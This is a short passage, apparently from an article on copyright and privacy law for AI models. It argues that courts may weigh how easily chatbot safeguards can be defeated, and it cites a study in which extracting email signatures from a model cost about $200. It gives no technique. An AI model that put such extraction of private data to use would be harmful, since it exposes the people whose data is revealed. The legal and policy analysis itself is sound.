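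Liu's team, which includes the copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg, also points out that courts have considered security before. In the Google Books case, the plaintiffs argued that hackers might steal the scanned books, and the court rejected this partly because Google's security was impressive. If it had been poor, the risk of leaks could have counted against Google even though ordinary users saw only short extracts. By the same reasoning, a court could consider how easily someone can defeat a chatbot's safeguards, as well as how often those safeguards fail by accident.

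The rate at which a model reveals private information in ordinary use is a poor measure of risk. One person looking for a particular home address can do serious harm, even if nobody else ever asks for it. According to Rijo, a draft Council of Europe report cites a study in which extracting email signatures cost about $200. For an open-weight model, realistic conditions also have to include fine-tuning, because people routinely download such models to adapt them.
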